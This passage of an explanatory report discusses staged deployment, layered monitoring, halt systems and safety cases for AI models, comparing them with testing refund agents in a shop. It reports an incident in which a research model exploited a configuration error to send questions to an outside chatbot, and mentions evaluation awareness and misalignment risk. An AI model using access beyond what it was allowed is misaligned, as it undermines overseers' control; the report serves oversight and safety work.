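A small trial can miss races, however. Suppose two customers want the last replacement kettle in stock, and the agents promise it to both. This can happen in the trial only if it includes both tickets. If the shop chooses 1% of tickets at random, the trial will include both tickets for only one in 10,000 such pairs. The shop should therefore also test the agents with simulated tickets at full load. Mars Pathfinder's resets happened under heavier loads than its team had tested.

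OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a staged release on a much larger scale. The company first keeps a model in an isolated research environment, then lets employees use it with access to the internet and internal systems, and finally releases it to the public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, and OpenAI has held back models that needed more time. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the company also tests a new model on past records from its coding tool before employees use it.

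OpenAI monitors all activity by its most capable research models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, from probes that read a model's internal activity to AI reviewers and investigators, after which people respond. The company tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The shop could do much of its monitoring far more cheaply with a program that compares refunds with purchases every minute.

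An incident on 20 September 2026 shows why detection is not enough. A research model exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese report, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the shop's agents were wrongly paying one refund a minute, they would pay 150 refunds in that time.

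OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher's program to carry out the command. The shutdown command for Remote Agent had the same advantage, since it worked without a response from the software. Output also stops if the control system itself fails. However, the 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice and understand the problem, which may have been most of the delay in September.

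If the shop stops an agent after it pays a refund but before it closes the ticket, another agent may pay the refund again after the restart. Testers can check for this by stopping the agents after each of their four calls, restarting them and looking for duplicate refunds in the payment records. This test is a proposal by analogy with ASTERIA, whose engineers looked for race conditions in the command that shut down its planner.

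Developers of the most capable models have to use all this evidence to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured arguments like those in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledges that making them equally rigorous for AI is difficult. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long argument of this kind. It concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

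Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the section's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

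The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing and no conclusion changed. Limited capability is a reason to trust the models METR considered, but this reason weakens as models become more capable, so later models will need stronger evidence from tests and safeguards to justify the same conclusion.
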